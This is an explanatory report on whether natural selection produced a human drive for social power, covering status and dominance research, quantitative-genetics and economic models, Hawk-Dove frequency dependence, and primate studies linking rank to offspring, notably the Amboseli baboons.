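# Does evolution explain the human drive for social power?

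## What would it mean for evolution to explain a drive for power?

Social power is the ability to get other people to do what one wants, whether by force, by control of things they need or because they willingly defer. Many people seek it, and some sacrifice a great deal for it. Many other primates seek it too, and their groups commonly have a hierarchy in which lower-ranking members give way to higher-ranking ones. Evolutionary biologists and psychologists propose that individuals who climbed these hierarchies left more offspring than those who did not, and that living people have inherited the dispositions that made their ancestors climb. This idea is hard to test. It needs evidence from primatology, behaviour genetics, anthropology and psychology, and there are competing explanations that involve no inherited wish for power. The answer also bears on artificial agents, which did not evolve,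 since some AI researchers treat human ambition as evidence about what goals such agents might have.

### Power, status, dominance and prestige

A landlord who can decline to renew a lease has social power over his tenant. The tenant may put up with a broken boiler without complaining, even if the landlord has made no threat. Some psychologists count only this kind of control as power. *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*, a comparison of children with other primates, cites a definition of power as controlling other people's outcomes by granting or withholding what they value. A wider definition also covers a doctor whose patients follow her advice because they trust her.

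*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) defines status roughly as relative access to contested resources within a group, including the deference and admiration of others. In an office, a person with high status gets the desk by the window and first pick of the holiday dates, and colleagues stop talking when she starts. Other researchers define status more narrowly. *Human Status Criteria* (Buss, Durkee and colleagues) limits it to rank based on respect and reputation. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines it as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, and explicitly distinguishes it from power. Its review of a wide literature supports the claim that people have a fundamental desire for status. Under its definition, this is evidence that people want others to respect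 them, but it leaves open whether they want to command.

In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White divided status into dominance and prestige, a distinction that is now standard in the field. Dominance is status that rests on the ability to harm others. A shift supervisor has it if his staff laugh at his jokes because he can give bad hours to anyone who doesn't. Prestige is status that others grant freely because a person has skills or benefits to offer. A retired mechanic has it if his neighbours bring him their cars and a few beers, and stay to watch him work. People seek out the mechanic, whereas they avoid the supervisor. Henrich and Gil-White explain the mechanic's following by learning. Ancestors who copied the most successful people acquired better skills, and those who won these people's favour by deferring to them could, in return, stay close and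 watch for longer.

People are often both admired and feared. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, point out that an admired leader attracts a coalition, which then lets him punish disloyal followers and outsiders. Researchers also disagree about how much dominance matters in our species. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) compared how well people's perceived ability to benefit others and their perceived ability to harm them predicted their status. Perceived benefits explained most of the variation, and the perceived capacity to harm added little or nothing. Zeng and colleagues reject the inference that coercion hardly matters, because in their review dominance reliably affects influence, group decisions and reproduction. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, a review of research on displays of pride, likewise treats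 intimidation and expertise as separate strategies that both work. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since the 2020 study concerned status in the minds of others, and a feared man may have little of that and still get his way.

In everyday use, "power" can also mean the ability to get things done, which savings, a driving licence and a strong back all provide. Wanting this kind of power needs no special explanation, because anyone who wants anything has a reason to want the means to get it. Wanting power over other people is more puzzling, because obedience is only one means among many, takes effort to win and keep, and makes enemies. The two overlap, since people do most large things through others. A farmer needs workers to bring in a harvest, but if the harvest is all he cares about, he stops wanting them once the barn is full. A farmer who still wants them has what one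 can call a power drive, a motive to gain or keep social power that operates even when the person has no further use for it in mind.

### Why a trait spread, and how it works

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in a heritable trait that affects how much they reproduce. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) illustrates this with finches that live mainly on nuts. The birds' beaks differ in shape, and offspring tend to have beaks like their parents'. Birds with beaks that crack nuts better more often live long enough to breed, so over many generations their beak shape can spread to the whole population. This requires no intention or foresight. Dispositions to behave in certain ways can spread by the same process. The paper's examples include a desire to climb a social hierarchy, which might improve a person's access to mates many years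 later. This example illustrates how indirectly a trait can affect reproduction, but the paper gives no data showing that the desire spread for that reason.

A story of this kind explains why a trait became common, but not what goes on inside the individual who has it. Biologists call the first an ultimate explanation and the second a proximate one. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011) summarises the difference as why a behaviour exists and how it works. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen split each type in two, and *Tinbergen's four questions* applies his scheme to fever. A proximate explanation of fever describes the mechanisms that detect infection and raise body temperature, and how those mechanisms develop. An evolutionary explanation describes the advantage that fever gives and the history of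 the mechanisms in earlier species. For a power drive, the proximate questions are what happens in a person when others give way (perhaps a rush of pleasure or relief) and how that response forms in childhood. The evolutionary questions are whether the ancestors that people share with chimpanzees already had the response, and how it affected their reproduction.

Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, would drop the word "ultimate" because biologists use it both for causes that lie far in the past and for adaptive function. His complaint has some force for power, since a wish for rank could be very old in the primate line and yet have done little for human reproduction in the last hundred thousand years. A long history would therefore not by itself establish a function. There is less dispute about separating the question of why a trait spread from the question of how it works. Even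 the opposing camps in a long argument about human cooperation accept that distinction, according to *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*.

A disposition can spread because it increased offspring without having offspring as its goal. People who overlook this tend to make one of two mistakes about ambition. Some say evolution can't be involved because a politician on the campaign trail isn't thinking about babies, and others say that deep down she must be. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives a good example of such a disposition. In Israeli kibbutzim, which are communal settlements, unrelated children who grew up together in small groups from their earliest years later showed no sexual interest in one another. The paper attributes this to a mechanism that dampens attraction towards anyone with whom a person shared early childhood. Among our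 ancestors, such companions were often close relatives, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding. In the kibbutz, it steered people away from suitable partners. They were acting on an inherited disposition, without calculating its effects, in surroundings that no longer matched those in which it had spread.

If a drive for power evolved, it would operate whether or not power still led to more children, so a man with a vasectomy could still love giving orders. This makes the theory more believable but also harder to refute, since its defenders can attribute any lack of reproductive benefit in modern life to a changed environment. Evidence against it has to come from other sources, for example societies whose conditions are closer to the ancestral ones, or the details of the motive itself.

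### Three explanations of the same ambition

A man might chair the same gardening club for twenty years without pay, complaining about the paperwork but defeating every challenger.

He may have inherited a final motive, which is a want for something for its own sake. On this account, people come to like power much as they come to like sugar, without having to discover what it is good for. The challenger upsets him simply because she threatens his position.

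Perhaps, though, he wants the chair as a means to something else. It gets him the sunniest plot and a say over the water rota, and he has worked out that staying in the post is the surest way to keep both. Evolution still plays a part, since it produced his appetites and his ability to plan, but selection never had to act on a desire for power itself. If this is right, his interest should fade once the post stops bringing him these benefits or he finds an easier way to get the sunny plot. Twenty years of unpaid paperwork seem to count against this account, though an observer may have missed what he gets out of it.

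He may instead have learned to value leading because he grew up among people who honoured chairmen and captains and praised him when he led. If so, ambition should vary a good deal with what a society admires, and it should be hard to find in children whom nobody has yet taught to admire it. Research on infants provides only indirect evidence on this. Zeng and colleagues review experiments in which babies of six to ten months used cues such as body size to predict who would yield to whom. By the end of the first year, infants also seem to grasp that if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. That is early to have learned this from culture, but babies can understand rank without wanting power themselves.

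A learned drive for power could also depend on evolution. If Henrich and Gil-White are right that selection shaped people to copy the successful, people may well copy their aims along with their skills. Ambition could then spread through an evolved capacity, without anyone inheriting a wish for power. Cultural habits may also follow reproductive advantage. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* notes that norms of food-sharing, which probably matter a lot for survival and offspring, depend heavily on local ecology and show little sign of descent from parent cultures, while languages, which matter less for fitness, may follow lines of descent more closely. "Nature or culture" is therefore too coarse a question. The accounts differ on whether people inherit the wish for power itself or only the ability to reason their way to it or learn it from others.

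All three accounts could be true of the man at the gardening club. He may have become chairman to get the plot, found that he enjoyed the role more than he expected, and enjoyed it partly because his father had been a chairman. Evidence is more likely to show how much each account explains than that only one is correct.

### What an inherited power drive requires

For selection to have produced a final motive for power, five things need to hold:

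1. People differed in how strongly they wanted power.
2. The differences were partly heritable.
3. Wanting power raised a person's rank.
4. Higher rank raised reproductive success, usually counted as the number of offspring who survive to a given age.
5. The motive spread because of this effect, and did not merely come along with some other trait.

Psychologists can measure differences in ambition among living people with questionnaires, or with experiments in which people can pay for control over others or give it up. Twin studies help estimate how heritable these differences are. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in ambition than fraternal twins, and both kinds of pair grew up in similar conditions, genes probably account for some of the difference between people.

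Finding out whether ambition is heritable would not settle whether it evolved. Tooby and Cosmides observe that once a gene has spread to everyone, it no longer creates heritable differences. Nearly all humans are born with two legs because of their genes, so a study of differences in leg number would find almost nothing inherited. Heritable differences in the motive had to exist while it was spreading, but they may since have disappeared. A finding that ambition is heritable can also mislead. von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that the pursuit of status may depend on adaptations that adjust behaviour to a person's other genetic qualities, such as strength or intelligence. Strong people would then tend to be more ambitious, and ambition would run in families even if everyone had the same genes for ambition.

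It is not obvious that wanting rank helps people get it. The best evidence would come from following people of similar ability over years and seeing whether the more ambitious ones rise. Where status rests mainly on prestige, people who visibly want it may put off those whose voluntary deference they need. Zeng and colleagues report that mobile hunter-gatherer communities watch for behaviour as mild as issuing commands and punish domineering people with anything from ridicule to execution. Under such conditions, a strong and open drive for power could easily have lowered a person's rank. To help someone gain rank, the drive would have had to be moderate, well hidden, or expressed only when it was safe.

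The link from rank to offspring has the most direct evidence. Primatologists compare rank with births and, where they have genetic samples, with paternity. Anthropologists make similar comparisons using family histories. Von Rueden and Jaeggi pooled 288 statistical associations between men's status and outcomes such as number of wives, births and surviving children. They included only nonindustrial societies so that contraception and modern medicine would not obscure the relationship. Their data cover only men, and they measure strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence rather than the desire for them. Health and vigor may also help a man both gain rank and father many children, so his rank need not be the reason he has more children.

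Whether the drive for power is a by-product is the hardest of the five questions. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers reproduce, while a by-product is a trait that came along with an adaptation. The whiteness of bones, for example, is a by-product of the calcium that makes them strong. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* adds the navel, left over from the umbilical cord, and the heat of a reading lamp. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the architectural word "spandrel" for such necessary side effects, and Gould defended the term in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*. He thought spandrels explained a great deal of human life, and proposed that even commerce and war might be side effects of a large brain. The love of power could plausibly be another, since clever animals that enjoy controlling their surroundings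 may also come to enjoy controlling each other.

To argue against this, an adaptationist has to show special design, meaning a fit between the trait and the problem it supposedly solved that is too close to be an accident. Tooby and Cosmides acknowledge that this is always an argument from probability. For power, the evidence would be a motive that develops reliably in very different upbringings and responds to the things that decide contests for rank, such as one's own strength, the number of one's allies and the odds of a challenge succeeding. The motive should also be specific to power over people. If people got the same satisfaction from commanding a crew as from taming a river or getting an old engine to start, a general taste for control would explain it well enough.

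## How can selection for offspring produce a wish for power?

### How fast ambition could spread

Animal breeders have a short formula for how much a herd changes from one generation to the next. If a wish for power is heritable and helps people leave offspring, the same formula gives a rough idea of how fast it could spread. It is the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the difference in a trait between the average of the parents of the next generation and the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from inherited differences. The response, R, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Suppose a farmer's cows give 20 litres of milk a day on average, and he breeds only from cows that give 24, using bulls from equally good stock. S is then 4 litres. If the heritability is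 0.25, R is 1 litre, so the daughters will give about 21 litres.

In nature nobody picks the parents. Some individuals simply leave more offspring than others, and the selection differential becomes a covariance:

S = cov(z, w)

Here z is the trait and w is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, call this the Robertson–Price identity and show how the breeder's equation follows from it. Only the inherited part of the trait, a, passes to the next generation, so the response to selection is cov(a, w). If the trait is the only cause of differences in fitness, cov(a, w) equals h² times cov(z, w), which is the breeder's equation.

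The following example is only an illustration, because nobody has measured all the quantities this calculation needs for a power drive. It assumes that the motive has a heritability of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 with status. It uses 0.19 for the correlation between status and offspring, the average that von Rueden and Jaeggi found for men in nonindustrial societies. It also assumes that relative fitness has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 0.7.

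1. If the motive affects offspring only through status, its correlation with offspring is 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.057.
2. The selection differential is 0.057 × 0.7, or about 0.040 standard deviations of the motive.
3. The response is 0.3 × 0.040, or about 0.012 standard deviations per generation.

This change is slow. If height changed at the same rate, children would be less than a millimetre taller than their parents. But after a hundred generations, or about 2,500 to 3,000 years, average ambition would have risen by 1.2 standard deviations. An average person would then be more ambitious than almost nine in ten of the people at the start. A correlation of 0.19 is therefore strong enough to matter over evolutionary time.

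This change is too fast to have gone on for long, so something must have slowed or stopped it. Over ten thousand generations, roughly the age of our species, it would add up to 120 standard deviations. For height, that would mean people about ten metres tall. *Indirect genetic effects* (Santostefano, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) notes that selection in one direction tends to use up the genetic variation it works on. Von Rueden and Jaeggi add that a high-status man may owe his success to an unusually good combination of genes, which mutation and the reshuffling of genes break up in his descendants. Greater ambition is probably also more dangerous, since a man who challenges everybody will sooner or later get hurt. If ambition settled near a balance long ago, people with a middling amount of it should have left the most offspring.

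The example also leaves out any effect of ambition on offspring that doesn't come through status. Ambitious people may neglect their children or die in fights, and a direct correlation of −0.057 between ambition and offspring would cancel the whole advantage from status. And it assumes that rank affects women's reproduction as much as men's. If rank had no effect on women's reproduction, the response would halve to 0.006, because children get half their genes from their mothers.

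Ambition and number of offspring could be correlated without either causing the other. Hajduk and colleagues found a similar case in superb fairy-wrens, a small Australian bird. They analysed the weights of 3,808 nestlings from 26 breeding seasons, and whether each bird survived its first four weeks out of the nest. Heavier nestlings survived more often, and weight was partly heritable, so the breeder's equation predicts that the birds should be getting heavier, but they aren't. The genes that made nestlings heavy showed no association with survival. Weight and survival rose and fell together within and between years, so good conditions probably improved both. If a well-fed childhood similarly raised both ambition and fertility in people, selection would not change ambition.

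Selection can't raise the average rank, because whenever one animal moves up, another moves down. It can still strengthen the tendency to win. In *Genetic correlations of direct and indirect genetic components of social dominance*, Tuliozi, Mantovani and colleagues (2023) studied cows in the Aosta region of the Italian Alps, where farmers stage bloodless contests between cows and breed from the winners. They analysed 37,996 contests from 20 years. Every contest had one winner and one loser, so the average cow won half her contests throughout. Yet the inherited tendency to win rose among cows born between 2000 and 2015, along with the inherited tendency to have heavy muscles around the neck and shoulders. Tuliozi and colleagues describe this as a "treadmill of competition". The genes that helped cows win also went with slower conception after calving, less milk and poorer udder health. Such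 drawbacks may be easier to see on a farm, where all the cows get enough to eat, than in the wild, where winners eat better. A drive for power could similarly have grown stronger for many generations without making individuals more powerful on average.

### Why people might want power itself

So far this report has treated the wish for power as a trait like any other, such as a longer beak. But it is odd that selection, which depends only on offspring, should favour wanting power. Someone who wanted only surviving children, and understood how rank helped them, would seek rank only as far as it helped.

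Several economists have considered this puzzle for wants in general. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people care about food for its own sake and not just as a means to having children. They answer that ancestors' success reflects information that individuals lack. Nobody can find out in one lifetime which diet leads to the most grandchildren, but people who liked fatty food left more descendants, who inherited the taste without needing to know why it helped. Mates with compatible immune systems also appear to smell good, so a woman who chooses a mate by smell gets the benefit even if she knows nothing about immune systems.

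Selection could not easily supply innate knowledge of how likely an act is to produce offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, point out that random mutations can easily make a sexual urge slightly stronger or weaker. Such mutations are far less likely to produce someone born knowing that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and how the odds change with the partner's age and health.

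Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem either, because people have too few children to learn from. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example with two options. Option A brings one child with probability 1/3 and two children with probability 2/3. Option B reverses these odds, so A is better on average, with 5/3 children against 4/3. One person tries each option once and then commits to the one that brought more children, tossing a coin if they tie. He ends up with B a third of the time. Another person is born preferring A and always chooses it. The experimenter's final choice brings 14/9 children on average and the other person's brings 15/9, which is enough for people born preferring A to double their numbers relative to the experimenters in about ten generations. If A is competing to be headman and B is staying out of it, a man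 who likes competing has more children on average than one who waits to see how many children it brings him.

These models treat natural selection as if it were the owner of a firm, writing a contract for a manager who knows the daily business better. This is only a metaphor for a long process in which people with some wants outbred people with others. The important point is that the ancestral record and a person's own observations contain different information, and the best choice uses both. Rayo and Robson calculate how strong a built-in want should be. To apply one of their examples to power, let x be the effort that a person puts into gaining rank, s the effort that ancestral experience favours, and t the effort that looks best from what the person can see. The best choice is a weighted average:

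x* = λs + (1 − λ)t

The weight λ is the ancestral record's share of the two sources' total precision. People will choose x* if they want offspring but also dislike straying from s, and the dislike has strength λ/(1 − λ). Suppose ancestral experience favours eight hours of politicking a week and a woman's own observations suggest four. If the ancestral record is three times as precise as her observations, λ is 0.75, the dislike has a strength of 3, and she spends seven hours on it. If her observations are three times as precise as the record, λ is 0.25, the strength is a third, and she spends five.

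She would do just as well without the built-in want if her own information were perfect, or if conditions had changed so fast that ancestral experience was worthless. In either case, λ in the formula is zero and she should care only about offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that if someone understands the consequences of her actions perfectly, any extra liking for the actions does harm, because it can only pull her away from the best choice. If her understanding is imperfect, a liking should make up for only the part of the benefit she fails to see. For example, someone who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship.

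This is a serious problem for the idea of an inherited power drive, because many of the benefits of rank are easy to see. A hungry man who watches the chief eat first can learn the value of rank without an inherited desire for it. Other benefits are harder to see. A man's rank may deter rivals without his knowing it, or bring his children useful allies twenty years later. According to these models, selection would produce an inherited desire for power only to the extent that rank had hidden or distant benefits like these, and that those benefits stayed much the same over many generations.

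Rayo and Robson compare two dangers to hikers on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, polar bears and rivers. Hikers worry more about the bears, although the rivers are more dangerous in total because hikers must cross so many. Approaching a large animal with fangs has rarely been worthwhile, so a built-in fear works well, but whether to cross a river depends on what is on the other side. Rank seems to resemble both cases. High rank may have been worth having in most groups for millions of years, but whether to challenge a particular rival depends on the rival's current allies. Selection might therefore produce a general liking for high rank and leave people to judge for themselves when to seek it.

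People could also inherit a readiness to learn the wish for power. Monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, but they quickly learn to fear them when they see another monkey react to a snake with fear. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers this way. Similarly, children might acquire a taste for leading by watching adults enjoy it, more easily than they would acquire a taste for some other activities.

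These models may also help explain why success so often fails to satisfy ambitious people. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, argue that selection favours a form of happiness that measures success against a moving benchmark. In a 2005 draft, they derive this from two limits. The brain can produce only so much pleasure, and people can't distinguish between options whose expected pleasure is nearly the same. The available pleasure is therefore best concentrated around what a person can currently achieve, much as the eye adjusts to the light. A person's own past results and those of her peers both indicate what she can achieve, so both affect the benchmark. A new head of department would be delighted for a month, get used to the job and start thinking about becoming dean. She may also overestimate how much she would enjoy being dean. Robson and Samuelson (2011),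 in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, suggest that selection could have produced people's tendency to overestimate the pleasure they will get from their choices.

However, comparing oneself with others is different from wanting to command them. *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* (Samuelson, 2004) models people who care about what others consume because it helps fill gaps in their own information about their surroundings. A farmer who envies his neighbour's harvest may have noticed that the local soil can yield more than he thought, but he has no wish to give the neighbour orders. These models therefore better explain why people keep striving for more than why they seek power over others.

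### Why ambition should vary

A strong wish for power may not spread to everybody, because its benefit depends on how many others have it. The standard illustration is the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals meet over a resource that is worth V to the one that gets it. A hawk fights until it wins or gets injured, and an injury lowers its payoff by C. A dove makes a show of aggression but runs away if the other attacks, and two doves share the resource. With V = 4 and C = 10, the average payoffs are as follows.

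| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | (4 − 10)/2 = −3 | 4 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 4/2 = 2 |

If a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p on average, and a dove earns 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. Both earn 1.2 when p is 0.4. If only 30% are hawks, a hawk earns 1.9 and a dove 1.4, so hawks become more common. If 50% are hawks, a hawk earns 0.5 and a dove 1.0, so hawks become rarer. The population therefore settles at 40% hawks, which is V/C. Biologists call this frequency dependence, because how well each strategy does depends on how common it is. Everyone would earn 2 in a population of doves alone, so even the hawks are worse off at 40% hawks. Hawks spread anyway because the first hawk among doves earns 4.

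Such a population could consist of 40% born hawks and 60% born doves, or of members who are all alike and play hawk in 40% of their contests. Many animals instead follow a cue, fighting if they already hold the territory and retreating if they don't. Similarly, people with the same inherited disposition could differ in how much they crave power because they are in different positions.

Competition for rank can also escalate, because success depends on being ahead of the others. *Diversifying evolution of competitiveness* (Baldauf, Engqvist and Weissing, 2014) simulates a population in which each individual spends a share c of its energy on competing. Those who compete better than average get a good resource, and the rest get a poor one. Each individual's number of offspring is then proportional to (1 − c)R, where R is the quality of its resource, so energy spent on competing is lost to reproduction.

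When the two resources were of similar quality (1.2 and 0.8), the population usually settled into a mix of moderately competitive individuals and individuals that did not compete at all. When the difference was large (1.8 and 0.2), competitiveness kept rising. An individual that was slightly more competitive than the rest got the good resource, its descendants took over, and then a slightly more competitive one appeared. Eventually competing took so much energy that an individual did better by accepting the poor resource and putting all its energy into offspring. If luck plays little part, this happens once the others put more than 80% of their energy into competing. Competitiveness then collapsed and began rising again. If luck decided most contests or the resources barely differed, competitiveness stayed low.

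When females could evolve preferences between males, they came to favour males with good resources, which made males even more competitive. In one simulation the population died out. TheScienceBreaker's *Feisty fish and birds with attitude*, a plain-language summary of modelling work on competitiveness, adds that lasting differences between individuals are more likely when good resources are rare, as top positions are in any hierarchy. It would be rash to draw conclusions about human history from these simulations, and Weissing warned in a University of Groningen press release that "extreme care is required" in applying such a simple model to people. Still, the simulations show that the existence of many unambitious people is not evidence against an evolved drive for power.

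### Is this a just-so story?

A theory that can explain both ambitious and unambitious people is open to suspicion. Critics call such explanations just-so stories, after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, such as the leopard's spots. Gould and Lewontin made a similar complaint about biologists who think of a plausible use for a trait and then stop looking for other explanations. The complaint is a serious one in the case of power, because defenders of the theory can already blame a changed environment if managing directors have few children, and can use the Hawk–Dove game to explain away people who don't crave power as doves.

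The objection still applies to the economists' models, which show that a built-in want would be useful under certain conditions but not that those conditions held for rank. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, argues that Robson's evolutionary scenarios overlook relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that taking those ideas seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Instead of a built-in want for rank, people might have a collection of quick rules of thumb, such as "don't back down in front of an audience". Someone who followed such rules could seem to want power without having any general wish for it.

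To answer the objection, defenders of the theory need predictions that could turn out to be false. The most basic is that higher rank should lead to more offspring in other primates and in human societies without modern contraception. Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested a riskier version. Foragers tend to be more egalitarian than farmers and herders, so status might raise their reproduction much less. Since people lived by foraging for most of human history, a weaker effect among foragers would have suggested that selection for status was weak for most of that time. They found no significant difference between foragers and the other groups in how much status raised reproduction.

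That result concerns the benefits of status and doesn't show whether people want power for its own sake. If they do, they should be willing to give up other things for it even when it brings them nothing else, and to pursue it even in societies that discourage doing so. The fact that people give up a contest when the odds turn against them is less informative, because an evolved drive should respond to the odds, but so would someone calculating how to get the best garden plot.

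The work on built-in wants suggests a sharper test. Samuelson and Swinkels try to explain why people can't resist cashews on the coffee table but will leave them in the pantry. In their model, people can often trust their own judgement about whether food is worth going out to get. They are less reliable judges of whether they can safely pass up food in front of them, because a famine may come even after many good years. It therefore helps if seeing available food makes them want it more. The same could apply to power if people are better at judging whether a bid for it will succeed than at judging what it is worth in the long run. A deputy who had never schemed for the top job would then find it hard to refuse once the boss resigned and the board offered it to her, even if the salary, the hours and her opinion of the job had not changed.

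## Do high-ranking primates leave more offspring?

Wild primates are good subjects for testing whether higher rank leads to more offspring. Researchers determine each animal's dominance rank by observing which others give way to it, and they use DNA from droppings to identify each infant's father. Primatologists call the top-ranked male the alpha.

### Queuing for mates

In 1962 the primatologist Stuart Altmann proposed the priority-of-access model to describe how a male's rank might help him have offspring. In baboons and some other primates, a male guards a fertile female by following her closely and keeping other males away, and he can guard only one at a time. In Altmann's model, males in effect queue for fertile females in order of rank. When only one female is fertile, the alpha guards her. When two are fertile, the second-ranking male guards the other, and the fourth-ranking male can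 guard a female only when at least four are fertile at once.

Suppose that over 100 days, one female is fertile on 70 days, two on 20 and three on 10, which makes 70 + 40 + 30 = 140 female-days. The alpha guards one female every day, so he gets 100 of the 140, or about 71%. The second male guards one on 30 days (21%), the third on 10 days (7%), and the rest get nothing. If three females had been fertile every day, the top three males would have had a third each. The benefit of being alpha therefore depends on how many females are fertile at the same time.

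The model assumes that males get access to females strictly in order of rank and that females accept whichever male guards them. Neither assumption is quite true, but researchers can calculate the share of offspring each male would have if both were, and compare it with his actual share.

### The baboons of Amboseli

Some of the most thorough tests come from the Amboseli basin in southern Kenya, where researchers have followed savannah baboons since 1971. The groups are stable and range from 15 to 130 animals, according to *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated*. Females stay in the group where they were born, while males usually leave around adulthood and fight for a place in another. Males tend to reach their highest rank at about age eight.

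In *Behavior predicts genetic structure in a wild primate group* (1996), Jeanne Altmann, Susan Alberts and colleagues carried out the first quantitative test of the model among wild primates. They used three years of genetic paternity data from one group and confirmed that dominant males had priority in reproduction.

Three years in one group could have been unusual, so Alberts, Watts and Altmann (2003), in *Queuing and queue-jumping*, looked at mating over 32 group-years (a group-year is one group observed for one year). Over the whole period, higher-ranking males had more access to fertile females. But when the researchers split the record into six-month blocks, rank did not predict mating in some of them. This happened when a group had many adult males, when the males differed greatly in age, and when alphas held their position only briefly. The link between rank and mating varied between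 blocks about as much as it does between baboon populations, or even between primate species. Earlier short studies disagreed about whether rank mattered, but many of them may have been right about the animals observed.

A male who mates often does not necessarily father many infants. Alberts, Buchan and Altmann (2006), in *Sexual selection in wild baboons*, identified the fathers of 208 infants conceived in seven groups over about 12 years. They also had reliable records of the males' ranks for 145 of these infants. The priority-of-access model predicted that alphas would father 84% of the 145, but they fathered only 34%. Alphas still fathered more than males of any other rank, with 60% more offspring than second-ranking males and over three times as many as third-ranking males.

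Results varied a lot around the average. In six periods, one male stayed alpha for at least seven months and several infants were conceived. The model's predictions fitted perfectly for one of these males and very badly for three. Alphas were more likely to father an infant the longer they had held the top rank, and less likely the more adult males the group had.

The alphas did 21% of the guarding but fathered 34% of the infants, so guarding females for longer explains only part of their success. On days when they could guard either a female who was about to conceive or one who was not, they guarded the one about to conceive 71% of the time, compared with 48% expected by chance. Lower-ranking males showed no such preference. Most of the difference came from avoiding adolescent females, who seldom conceive. Alphas may be choosier because they will probably get another chance soon.

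### A short time at the top

The average Amboseli alpha keeps his position for eight months. Altmann and colleagues found that differences between males were smaller over long periods than over short ones because ranks kept changing. In the example above, the top three males got 71%, 21% and 7% of the female-days. If they rotated, with each spending a third of his time in each position, each would end up with about a third of the female-days.

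Selection depends on how many offspring individuals leave over their whole lives, so comparing males at a single time is weak evidence for an inherited power drive. In a baboon group, such a comparison might include a nine-year-old in his prime and a fifteen-year-old who held high rank years ago. If every male spent the same amount of time at high rank, the link between rank and offspring would only reflect age, and more ambitious males would leave no more offspring than the others.

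Males father very unequal numbers of offspring. Of the 103 adult males in the 2006 study, 50 fathered none of the 208 infants. One male, ROC, fathered 16 of the 38 infants conceived while he was present as an adult, whereas another, GOL, was present for 50 conceptions and fathered one. These figures probably exaggerate lifetime differences, because the study covered only a small part of some males' lives. The number of conceptions for which a male was present explained 29% of the variation in how many offspring he had. Reproductive success therefore depends in good part on staying alive and staying in a group with fertile females, whatever a male's rank.

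In other mammals, too, males seem to breed for less time where success brings more offspring. *Costs of mating competition limit male lifetime breeding success in polygynous mammals*, a comparison across species, found that males breed for a shorter time where one male can monopolise several females than where each male defends one female at a time. A count of offspring in a single year will therefore make high rank look most valuable in the species where males keep it for the shortest time.

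### Other primates and other mammals

Alphas elsewhere often come closer to the model. *Dominance Rank and Access To Estrous Females in Male Savanna Baboons* (Bulger 1993) found that alphas in another population of savannah baboons guarded females on 86% of the days that the model predicted. Among crested macaques, alpha males fathered 12 of the 14 infants in *Female fertile phase synchrony, and male mating and reproductive skew*. By contrast, *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* found little reproductive skew, meaning that males shared paternity fairly evenly. Senja fathered an infant although he was subordinate to Codet, who had no known offspring. That analysis covered only six offspring, so it is weak evidence about orangutans in general.

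Alberts and colleagues also discuss comparisons across primate species, in which most correlations between male rank and mating success are positive and high-ranking males monopolise females more effectively where they have fewer rivals. One of these comparisons pooled 32 studies of 75 groups.

The primatologist Fred Bercovitch pointed out that including adolescent males, who rank below every adult and father almost no infants, can inflate the correlation between rank and offspring. Some of the larger published correlations are probably too high for this reason. Suppose that five adult males father two infants each and five adolescents father none. Rank makes no difference among the adults, yet across all ten males the correlation between high rank and offspring is 0.87. Alberts and colleagues therefore left adolescents out of their analysis of rank, and higher-ranking adults still fathered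 more infants. In the comparison of 75 groups, the relationship also held among males of the same age class. The inclusion of adolescents therefore doesn't account for the overall pattern.

Females seldom lack mates, so rank would have to help them in other ways, such as by securing food or protecting infants. *Fitness-Related Benefits of Dominance in Primates* (Majolo, Schino and colleagues, 2012) combined 94 studies of 25 primate species. Dominant males mated more and had more offspring than subordinates. The infants of dominant females were more likely to survive their first year. However, dominant females did not feed significantly better than other females. They also did not have more offspring once the analysis accounted for how closely related species tend to be alike. The sample was mostly Old World monkeys, such as baboons and macaques, and included only three ape species.

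In *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals*, Shivani, Huchard and Lukas (2022) collected 444 results from 187 studies of 86 mammal species and converted them to correlations. Higher-ranking females generally reproduced more successfully. The effect was larger for the production of offspring than for survival, and it was largest in species such as meerkats, where a single dominant female breeds and the others help to raise her young. It was also larger than usual in groups of unrelated females. Rank did not matter more where food was scarce, which contradicted the researchers' prediction. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, so the true effect may be smaller than their average.

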